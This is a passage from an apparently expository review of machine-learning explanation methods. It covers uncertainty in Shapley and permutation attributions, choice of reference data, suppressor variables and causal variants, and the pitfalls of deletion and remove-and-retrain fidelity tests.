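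Two features' intervals can overlap even when one feature always ranks above the other. For one district, with samples of 0.4%, the interval for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, but housing age ranked above all three at every corner. The attributions depend on the same unknown probabilities and can rise and fall together, so the analyst has to compare them within each distribution. Income did rank above proximity to the ocean at 4 of the 256 corners, but with samples of 6.4%, proximity to the ocean always ranked first.

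The independence assumption is clearly false for these data. California runs from north-west to south-east, so districts further north also tend to be further west. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge this but chose independence because, as Van den Broeck and colleagues showed, even simple forms of dependence can make a single attribution hard to compute. Their intervals cover uncertainty about how common each feature is but not about which features occur together, so the real uncertainty could be much larger.

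### Intervals for uncertain predictions

Other interval methods deal with uncertainty in the model's predictions. A classifier trained on few rows gives unreliable class probabilities, so Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, replace each predicted distribution with a set of plausible ones. A feature's contribution is how much closer learning it brings the prediction to the one made with all features known. The distance between two sets of distributions can take a range of values, so each attribution becomes an interval.

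Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, object that it is unclear when these intervals contain a tree model's ordinary Shapley values, because the definitions differ. Their method keeps the tree's splits fixed and calculates how far the attributions could move if a few unlabelled rows were added to its leaves. A leaf with n positive cases among N rows returns n/N. Adding m unlabelled rows turns this output into a range from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). With two extra rows, the range is 0.25 to 0.75 for a leaf with one positive case out of two, but only 0.49 to 0.51 for a leaf with 50 out of 100.

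Each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so the ranges of those outputs determine its range. The weights depend on the background data, which Zhu and colleagues keep fixed. Their interval for an attribution can therefore be narrow even if different background data would change the attribution considerably.

### Training rows or held-out rows?

A model that has memorised its training data can make a useless feature look important. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the only feature, z, is a random number unrelated to it. The model finds the training row with the closest z and returns that row's outcome. It is always right on the training rows and right half the time on new ones. The results below use squared error.

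| Rows | Error before shuffling z | Error after shuffling z | Permutation importance | Average absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Held-out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The feature z has importance on the training rows because shuffling it breaks the match between each row and its memorised outcome. Held-out rows have no memorised outcomes, so the importance of z there is zero. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature improves predictions for new people should therefore use held-out rows.

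The last column doesn't change because an ordinary Shapley attribution explains the model's output without comparing it to the outcome. The average output is 1/2 and each prediction is 0 or 1, so z gets an attribution of 1/2 or −1/2 for everyone. This is correct because the model does depend on z, even though z is useless for predicting new outcomes. Using held-out rows removes noise features from Shapley attributions only if the analyst applies the Shapley formula to the model's error instead of its output.

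### Choosing a comparison group

Merrick and Taly interpret an attribution as a contrast between the input and the reference distribution. A bank might want to know why an applicant's score differs from the average applicant's, or from the scores of people who repaid their loans. Answering each question requires different reference data.

*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains a model's prediction of a football player's market value, for a goalkeeper with a reflexes score of 82. Compared with all players, his reflexes raise the predicted value. Compared with other goalkeepers they raise it less, and compared with the most valuable goalkeepers they lower it. In a linear model, the attribution would be β_i(x_i − μ_i). Only the reference mean μ_i would change, and the attribution would change sign when μ_i passed 82.

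Woźnica and colleagues think goalkeepers, or only the best goalkeepers, are a better reference for advising this player on how to raise his value. They also plot how his predicted value changes when only his reflexes score changes, which shows more directly whether a higher score would help.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects a separate background for each anomaly, using rows that resemble it. This can make the replacement values more realistic. But if the rows are so similar that the model also flags them as anomalies, the attributions have little difference left to explain.

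A dishonest analyst can also manipulate the result through the choice of reference data. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart disease dataset so that the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged. A partial dependence plot on the original data showed the model's output rising steadily with one feature, but the same model's plot on the altered data no longer showed this trend. An auditor who checks only the single-feature distributions would miss the change. Woźnica and colleagues recommend checking such plots on several datasets, such as the training and test data.

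### When attributions change over time

If the model and the background stay the same but the attributions for new people look different, the new people must differ from the earlier ones in a way that affects the model. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, turn this into a test. They compute attributions for held-out rows from the original population and for new rows, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If this classifier does better than chance on rows it has not seen, the attributions have shifted. They use held-out rows because the original model may have overfitted its training rows.

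Such a test can detect changes that don't alter the distribution of predictions. Suppose the model is f = x1 + x2, and x1 was originally uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but with the original background, the attributions to x1 now range from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5. Changes in features the model never uses don't affect the test, because their marginal attributions stay at zero.

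This works only if the analyst keeps the original background. If everyone's x1 rises by 1 and the analyst also updates the background, the attributions in this model stay the same.

Tests on attributions do not always have a clear advantage over simpler tests. In one simulation by Mougan and colleagues, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on the attributions clearly detected the change, while tests on each feature separately did not. But when the two features have mean zero and are uncorrelated in the background data, each attribution for their product is half the prediction, so a test on the predictions would have worked too. In an experiment with census data, the researchers added people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. Their detector's score had a correlation of 0.98 with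 the group's share, compared with 0.99 for a standard test on the input features.

The attributions are more useful for finding which features are involved. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The attributions differed least from the 2014 ones in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from place of birth.

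No test of this kind can detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome. In a recession, people with the same incomes and debts may default more often than before. The model's inputs, outputs and attributions would look the same, and the bank would see that the predictions were wrong only after collecting enough new outcomes.

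## When can an attribution be read as a finding about the world?

An attribution describes a model's predictions, but researchers often use it as evidence about the outcome. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs near one input). They judged that 42.5% of the papers, and 16.1% of those in leading journals, treated explanations of a model as facts about the data. In one example, researchers used SHAP values to say which smartphone features customers prefer.

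### The attribution of the best predictor

To judge whether an attribution is right about the world, we need a correct answer to compare it with. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines that answer as the result for the best predictor, f* = E[Y | X], when the replacement values come from the population distribution P. The definition covers partial dependence and permutation importance, and it extends naturally to Shapley values.

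This target may not exist for marginal methods, because they can require the value of f* at impossible inputs, where f* is undefined. In the coin example, the best predictor therefore has no marginal attribution. Conditional attributions don't have this problem.

Let φ(f, P) be the attribution of a model f with replacements from P. An analyst has a trained model f̂, an estimated reference distribution P̂ and a computed attribution φ̂, which differs from the target by

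φ̂ − φ(f*, P) = [φ̂ − φ(f̂, P̂)] + [φ(f̂, P̂) − φ(f̂, P)] + [φ(f̂, P) − φ(f*, P)]

The brackets are the Monte Carlo error, the error in the reference distribution and the model error. Suppose the features are independent and the expected outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a feature with mean 1. Someone with the value 3 should get an attribution of 2·(3 − 1) = 4. The trained model has a slope of 1.8, and the feature's mean is 1.2 in the training sample and 1.3 in the 100 background rows. The computed attribution is therefore 1.8·(3 − 1.3) = 3.06. Of the total error of −0.94, −0.18 is Monte Carlo error, −0.36 is error in the reference distribution and −0.40 is model error. Using the whole training sample as background would remove only the Monte Carlo error.

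### Retraining the model

Confidence intervals for a fixed model, such as the SHAP intervals described earlier, leave out the model error. Molnar and colleagues capture part of it by asking what would happen with a different training set. Imagine training the same kind of model on many fresh samples from the population. The bias is the difference between these models' average attribution and the target, and the variance measures how much the individual attributions scatter around that average:

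E[(φ(f̂, P) − φ(f*, P))²] = bias² + variance

Partial dependence is an average of the model's outputs, so it is unbiased if the outputs are. Permutation importance can be biased even when the outputs are not. Under squared error, if the outputs are unbiased, the expected permutation importance equals the true importance plus the average variance of f̂ on the shuffled rows, minus the average variance of f̂ on the real rows. As described earlier, retrained models disagree most on the unrealistic rows that shuffling produces, so ordinary permutation importance tends to be too high when features are correlated. If the feature's values are instead drawn conditionally on the other features, the altered rows have the same distribution as the real ones and the two variances cancel.

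In practice the analyst has only one dataset, so the usual substitute for fresh samples is to train m models on random resamples of its rows and compute each model's attribution on the rows left out of its training. If the m results have variance s², the variance of their average would be s²/m if they were independent, but they aren't, because the resamples share many rows. If the dataset happens to exaggerate an effect, all m models will probably exaggerate it too, and the differences between them won't show this. Training more models makes s²/m understate the uncertainty even more, because it shrinks towards zero although the analyst has learned nothing new about the population.

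If any two of the results have correlation ρ, a little algebra gives the variance of their average as

s² · [1/m + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

Molnar and colleagues use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces ρ/(1 − ρ) with the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

The correction was tested by simulating data 10,000 times and recording the coverage, or how often a 95% interval contained its target value. The results below are for 1,000 rows, with the outcome x1 − x2 plus noise and resamples drawn with replacement.

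| Model | Quantity | Uncorrected | Corrected | Fresh data for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Partial dependence | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Linear regression | Permutation importance | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | Partial dependence | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | Permutation importance | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | Partial dependence | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
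| Decision tree | Permutation importance | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The correction helps a lot but often leaves the intervals too narrow. It in effect assumes that ρ equals the share of test rows, here 0.368. If an estimate behaves like an average of its training rows, the estimates from two random subsamples of 63.2% of the rows have a correlation of 0.632. This higher correlation would reduce the coverage of the corrected intervals to about 0.78, close to the 0.80 that Molnar and colleagues found for the partial dependence of a linear regression when they drew subsamples without replacement.

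The coverage figures also don't account for bias, because the simulation counted an interval as correct if it contained the average over retrained models. In another simulation, the outcome depended on squares, products and a square root of the features, which a linear regression can't represent. Its corrected intervals for partial dependence still had a coverage of 0.89, so a narrow interval can be centred on the wrong value. The method also doesn't include the uncertainty in estimating a conditional distribution.

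Even so, retraining can prevent some mistakes. Molnar and colleagues used data on 918 patients to predict heart disease and measured conditional permutation importance. With a single random forest, cholesterol was among the three most important features. When they averaged the importance over 15 retrained forests, the patient's sex and an electrocardiogram (ECG) measurement taken during exercise ranked above cholesterol. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of a segment of the ECG had intervals that excluded zero.

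### Filling in missing values

Many datasets have missing values, which analysts replace with estimates before training (imputation). Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, studied how imputation affects the intervals. They simulated 1,000 rows with correlated features, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, imputed them in several ways, and computed corrected intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and average absolute SHAP values. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

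Two of their methods fill each gap once, either with the feature's mean or with a random forest's prediction. The later steps then treat these guesses as if someone had measured them. Multiple imputation instead creates M complete datasets with different plausible values and analyses each one separately. Rubin's rules combine the results:

total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/M) · variance between datasets

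The last term represents the uncertainty about the missing values, and a single imputation can't estimate it. Golchian and Wright used 40 imputations when 40% of values were missing.

For boosted trees with 40% of values missing, only multiple imputation usually came close to the nominal coverage of 0.95. Filling gaps with the mean did especially badly for permutation importance and SHAP. Filling them with a random forest's predictions worked almost as well as having complete data when 10% of values were missing, but much worse at 40%. One version of multiple imputation, which fills gaps with values from similar rows, worked well for the linear outcome but less well for permutation importance and SHAP with the nonlinear one. Coverage with multiple imputation could also fall when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself, as when people with high incomes refuse to report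 their income.

A low prediction error doesn't rule out these problems. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values in a dataset on the quality of 1,599 red wines. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. But with mean imputation, the importance of alcohol, the top feature, was far too low. A linear model gives alcohol an attribution of zero for any wine with exactly average alcohol. If 40% of the wines are assigned that average and the slope doesn't change, alcohol's average absolute attribution drops by 40%.

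### Models that fit equally well

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish between auditing a model and scientific inquiry. An auditor asks how one model makes its predictions, so it doesn't matter whether other models predict equally well. A scientist wants to know about the process that produced the data. If the models that fit the data equally well (a Rashomon set) have different explanations, the scientist can't simply choose one.

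When features are strongly correlated, many different models can predict almost equally well. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has a correlation of 0.99 with x1, and both features and the noise have variance 1. The expected squared error is 1 for the model f = x1 and 1.02 for f = x2. With 100 held-out rows, the difference between their errors has a standard error of about 0.03, so the analyst can't tell which model is better. Yet a marginal attribution gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second.

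Marx and colleagues propose three kinds of interval for the attribution of the best model, meaning the one with the lowest loss in the population. One kind covers the attributions of all models that fit the sample well enough. Suppose that, with 95% probability, every model's average loss in the sample is within ε of its loss in the population. The best model's loss in the sample is then at most 2ε above the lowest loss in the sample. So the range of attributions among all models within 2ε of that lowest loss contains the best model's attribution with at least 95% probability. The researchers find the lower end of this range by training models to minimise a mixture of the loss and the attribution, and the upper end by using minus the attribution instead.

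The Bayesian version starts with a prior (a probability distribution over possible models), updates it with the data, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting attributions. If this update is too hard to compute, the conformal version can replace the Bayesian one. It draws models from the prior, simulates outcomes from each, trains a new model on the simulated data, and measures how far the new model's attribution is from the correct one. The interval is wide enough to cover 95% of these errors.

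The methods were tested on 100 linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and 100 rows of data per model. The quantity of interest was each feature's average absolute Shapley value.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on random subsamples | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Every model that fits well enough | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 0.96 | 1.05 |

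Refitting produced narrow intervals that missed the correct value about half the time. The refitted models were ridge regressions, which tend to divide the weight between correlated features. If only one of two correlated features matters, most of the refitted models underestimate its importance, so comparing them doesn't reveal this bias.

The better intervals depend on assumptions. When the prior had the wrong mean, Bayesian coverage dropped to 0.75, while conformal coverage was 0.99. All three methods also assume that the true relationship is among the models considered. If it isn't, they describe the best model in the chosen class, which can fit the world poorly.

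### Agreement with known effects

Wang and colleagues tested how often explanations match the truth by simulating 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions, using three levels of each. For each dataset they tuned several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, and explained the best one.

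They measured whether the explanations agreed with the true outcome function in direction and in strength. For direction, they changed one feature, kept the others fixed, and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. For LIME, they used the sign of the local coefficient instead. If the true outcome hardly changed, the explanation counted as agreeing if it also stayed nearly constant. For strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value in the trained model and in the true function, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

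Agreement was high on average but much lower on some datasets. The rank correlation for SHAP fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. LIME's worst scores for direction were also about 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve. A researcher with a single real dataset doesn't know the true function, so they can't tell directly whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

More accurate models had better explanations. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy was associated with an increase of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a good explanation. Each dataset had ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, yet in one case the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between features reduced agreement the most, though nonlinear terms and interactions also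 reduced it. The number of features had little effect.

Disagreement between good models' explanations can serve as a warning. Across the datasets, the similarity of the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.792 with the strength score, while the similarity of their predictions had a correlation of only 0.088. Models with similar predictions about who will buy a product may therefore still have different explanations. Similar SHAP rankings were a much weaker guide to the direction of effects, with a correlation of 0.326. Averaging the ten models' explanations improved SHAP's direction scores a little, but some datasets still had poor results.

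Wang and colleagues advise using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with a causal method. Their simulations support this advice. If anything, the simulations are too favourable to SHAP and LIME, because every simulated outcome was a function of the features, as in the gene-discovery experiment described earlier. In real data, the outcome may influence the features.

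### A useful feature that is unrelated to the outcome

Suppose the analyst has the best predictor and knows the population distribution exactly. The attributions then have no error at all, but they may still suggest effects that don't exist. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The patient's blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

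where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are.

Breakfast still helps to predict diabetes, because it explains part of the glucose reading. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of diabetes are 0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3), where G is the glucose reading and C is the size of the breakfast. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99.9% after a very small breakfast (C = 10), 21% after an average one and about 0.01% after a very large one (C = 110). Statisticians call C a suppressor variable, because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

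The conditional attributions for the patient with the huge breakfast follow from four probabilities.

| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.150 |
| Only C = 110 | 0.150 |
| Only G = 130 | 0.177 |
| Both | 0.000 |

φ_C = ½ (0.150 − 0.150) + ½ (0.000 − 0.177) = −0.089

φ_G = ½ (0.177 − 0.150) + ½ (0.000 − 0.150) = −0.061

The breakfast gets the larger share of the credit for the low prediction. This is correct as a description of prediction, but a reader could wrongly conclude that eating a lot of carbohydrate protects against diabetes. Retraining the model or comparing it with other accurate models wouldn't expose the mistake, because every accurate model of these data has to use C in this way.

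Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so glucose is what causal inference calls a collider. Diabetes and breakfast are unrelated among all patients, but among patients with the same glucose value, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. Breakfast's negative attribution comes entirely from the order in which glucose is already known when breakfast is added.

Partial dependence has a similar problem if it uses marginal replacements. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses the best predictor for another problem with two features. The marginal plot for the suppressor is flat only if the features are uncorrelated, while the conditional plot is always flat because the suppressor alone carries no information about the outcome. A conditional Shapley value lacks this advantage because it also averages over cases in which other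 features are known.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, changes how the calculation treats the features that are already known. An ordinary conditional calculation observes their values. cc-Shapley sets them by intervention, using Pearl's do notation, and still only observes the feature of interest. The contribution of feature j to a subset S becomes

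E[Y | x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights.

Suppose an experimenter fixes the patient's glucose at 130 with an infusion. The value then gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so learning what the patient ate doesn't change the probability of diabetes. The breakfast's contribution is zero in both orders, and so is its cc-Shapley value. More generally, Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, implies that the feature is independent of the outcome.

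Glucose keeps its attribution of −0.061 because nothing in the example influences the choice of breakfast, so fixing the breakfast is equivalent to observing it. The cc-Shapley values therefore add up to −0.061, although the prediction is 0.150 below the average. Martin and Haufe write that the information in the suppressor now counts towards the feature it helps. But glucose had the same attribution in the ordinary calculation, and the breakfast's −0.089 is dropped, not reassigned to glucose. Anyone who needs attributions that add up to the prediction can't use cc-Shapley.

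A simpler way to avoid suppressors is to report E[Y | x_j] − E[Y] for each feature alone. This misses features that matter only in combination, as DFAX did in the earlier example of two coin tosses. Martin and Haufe's own example, the product of two tosses each scored 0 or 1, doesn't show this failure, because learning that one toss is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

In another simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also affects two blood sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values make a high index appear to lower the risk, because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values have the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also analysed real data on eight proteins, predicting the level of one from the others. The protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target on its own, but its ordinary Shapley values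 were mixed or negative. With cc-Shapley, the slight positive association remained. The choice of method therefore matters in real data, though the reliability of the cc-Shapley result depends on that of the causal graph used.

The method's main limitation is that it needs that graph, which the data alone usually can't determine. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. Each contribution requires two fitted models, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features.

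A cc-Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature either, because the method only observes the feature of interest. A high glucose value gets a positive attribution because diabetes raises glucose, but raising someone's glucose doesn't give them diabetes in this example. A related method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature of interest as well. It gives both features zero here, which is correct for finding causes of diabetes but useless for choosing a diagnostic test.

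### Conclusions that survive

Some conclusions about the world need very few assumptions. For example, a researcher can show that a feature, taken on its own, is associated with the outcome by comparing average outcomes at different values of the feature, without a machine-learning model.

Conditional permutation importance can show that a feature contains information about the outcome that the other features lack. If it contained none, replacing its values with draws from its conditional distribution, given the other features, would leave the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, so the expected error of any fixed model would stay the same. If the error on held-out rows rises by more than chance can explain, the feature must therefore contain extra information, even if the model is poor. This conclusion requires representative data and a correct conditional distribution for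 the feature. An importance of zero doesn't show that the feature lacks extra information, because the model may have missed the relationship. The breakfast would correctly pass this test because it helps to interpret the glucose value.

Reading the size or ranking of attributions as a finding about the world requires a model close to E[Y | X] and a reference distribution close to the population's. The uncertainty interval has to allow for retraining, missing values and other models that fit equally well. Even then it may not cover the bias, so agreement between very different kinds of model is useful evidence but not proof.

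For a claim about causes, the researcher also has to know where the other features stand in the causal graph. Under the right conditions, the marginal calculation gives a causal effect:

E[f*(x_j, X_rest)] = E[Y | do(X_j = x_j)]

The partial dependence of the best predictor on X_j shows how X_j affects the outcome if the other features include every common cause of X_j and the outcome, none of them is a consequence of X_j or of the outcome, and every value of X_j can occur with every combination of the others. In the earlier example of treatment intensity and severity of disease, it would show how treatment affects the risk of death, provided that severity was the only common cause and doctors recorded it before treatment began. If they recorded severity afterwards, the treatment could already have changed it, and the partial dependence could be misleading about the effect.

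## Do tests of an attribution's fidelity escape the same problem?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a complex model, so researchers test a method's attributions indirectly, usually with the deletion test, which is called pixel flipping when applied to images. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it, the tester removes features one step at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. The comparisons of DFAX and the joint baseline method described earlier used tests of this kind.

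To remove a feature, the tester has to put something in its place, just as the attribution method did. A photograph with black squares or a sentence full of gaps is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output falls, the test can't show whether the cause is the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input.

Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of the permutation paper), Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so about 63 of the 76 points lost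 came from the first classifier's unfamiliarity with such images.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues turned this retraining into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a classifier from scratch on the altered images. They judge a ranking to be better when this classifier is less accurate. To compare 18 attribution methods on three datasets, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each.

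Several popular methods did badly, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

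Hooker and colleagues use an artificial dataset of 16 features to defend retraining. All 16 contain varying amounts of the same random noise, and four also contain a weak signal that determines the outcome. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with ROAR it stayed the same until all 12 were gone, which they consider the correct result.

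The formula for the data suggests another interpretation. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, so a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 other features to cancel it. These features are suppressors, like the breakfast in the diabetes example. Removing them harms the fitted model, but a new model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features. On this interpretation, the ordinary deletion test correctly measures what the fitted model relies on, while ROAR correctly measures where the data contain information on the outcome.

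Like drop-and-refit importance, ROAR can therefore make an important feature look useless if another feature duplicates it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more features are removed.

### Why accepted methods did badly

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) explains ROAR's results by the signs of the attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the largest positive values first, so pixels with strongly negative values remain, and these may be part of the object.

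This can happen even when a pixel supports the right class. Suppose a classifier chooses between "kite" and "aeroplane", and both start with a score of 0, which gives each a probability of 50%. A patch of wing raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the score for "aeroplane" by 2. The probability of "kite" then falls to 27%, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "kite". If ROAR removes everything else, a new classifier can still learn to recognise kites from the patch.

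Ranking the pixels by absolute value solves this part of the problem, but the researchers prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They also adjust only the classifier's last layer, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining when done with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

They combine the two directions into one score, the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the most important pixels and the curve for removing them. A random ranking scores about zero.

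| Classifier and dataset | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues had expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theoretical basis, and they treat the agreement as support for their test. The support is weak because the test replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, and the other two methods have no baseline. They argue that an attribution makes sense only relative to its baseline. That is a good reason to use the baseline when checking Integrated Gradients on its own, but using it in a comparison gives the method an advantage. The advantage doesn't guarantee a win, as the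 transformer result shows. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the most important pixels, and found that the scores were then too similar to distinguish the methods.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each photograph in a dataset of birds. Retrained classifiers reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither removal method uses information about the model. The results differ because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a classifier can reconstruct much of the missing content when the gaps are scattered.

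Blurring an attribution map makes the removed pixels clump together. It can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may score well partly because of the same effect, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map with no information about the model gets the better score. The two features are independent coin tosses, and the outcome equals the first. Half of the models rely on the second feature. One method correctly identifies the feature each model relies on, while another always selects the first. The latter gets the better ROAR score, because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the outcome.

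*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained classifier can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, whose outline may reveal the object. ROAD, a later variant, is meant to reduce this leak, but Song and colleagues found that blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Another response is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the model never saw the symbol in training, so its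 output for the symbol depends largely on its random initial weights and the designer's settings. The explanation would mislead a user who expects it to reflect what the model learned from data.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of every sentence to each batch of training data, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the differences in accuracy between ways of hiding a word, such as deleting it, replacing it with the mask symbol or excluding it from the network's attention. Without the extra training, the choice of method could change accuracy by more than ten points.

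Training on masked text also changed the test scores. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the most important words are removed, so a high score is supposed to indicate a good explanation. For a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. These best scores averaged 55.8 for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on masked text. They conclude that ordinary models get good scores too easily, because an unfamiliar input can push their confidence close to 0 or 1.

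This works only if the organisation that uses the model is willing to train it this way. If it trains a second model for explanation, the test evaluates the second model.

### Missing regions in images

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined what classifiers predict when parts of a photograph are blacked out. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", which reasonably describe a picture covered in black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions had little to do with the original object. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

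The same problem affects both the explanations and the tests. The researchers computed LIME explanations with eight different replacement colours, and for ResNet-50 these agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations did. They then applied a deletion test to four rankings: an explanation of the network itself, one of an identical network trained from a different random start, one of a different type of network, and a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random one.

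Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the analyst can leave patches out instead of painting them black, and the explanations no longer depend on a replacement colour. When patches were left out, a transformer mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related one, and its own explanation did best in the deletion test. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also reduced the bias considerably.

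A cheaper correction adjusts only the model's outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as showing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, the prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear formula to its output scores:

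corrected scores = W · scores + b

MCal fits a matrix W and constants b so that predictions for altered inputs match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. A model with two classes needs only six numbers, and the fitting can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Bias increases with the share of missing features, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each share. MCal reduced the bias for images, text and tables, and on the brain scans it improved the test scores of LIME and SHAP explanations.

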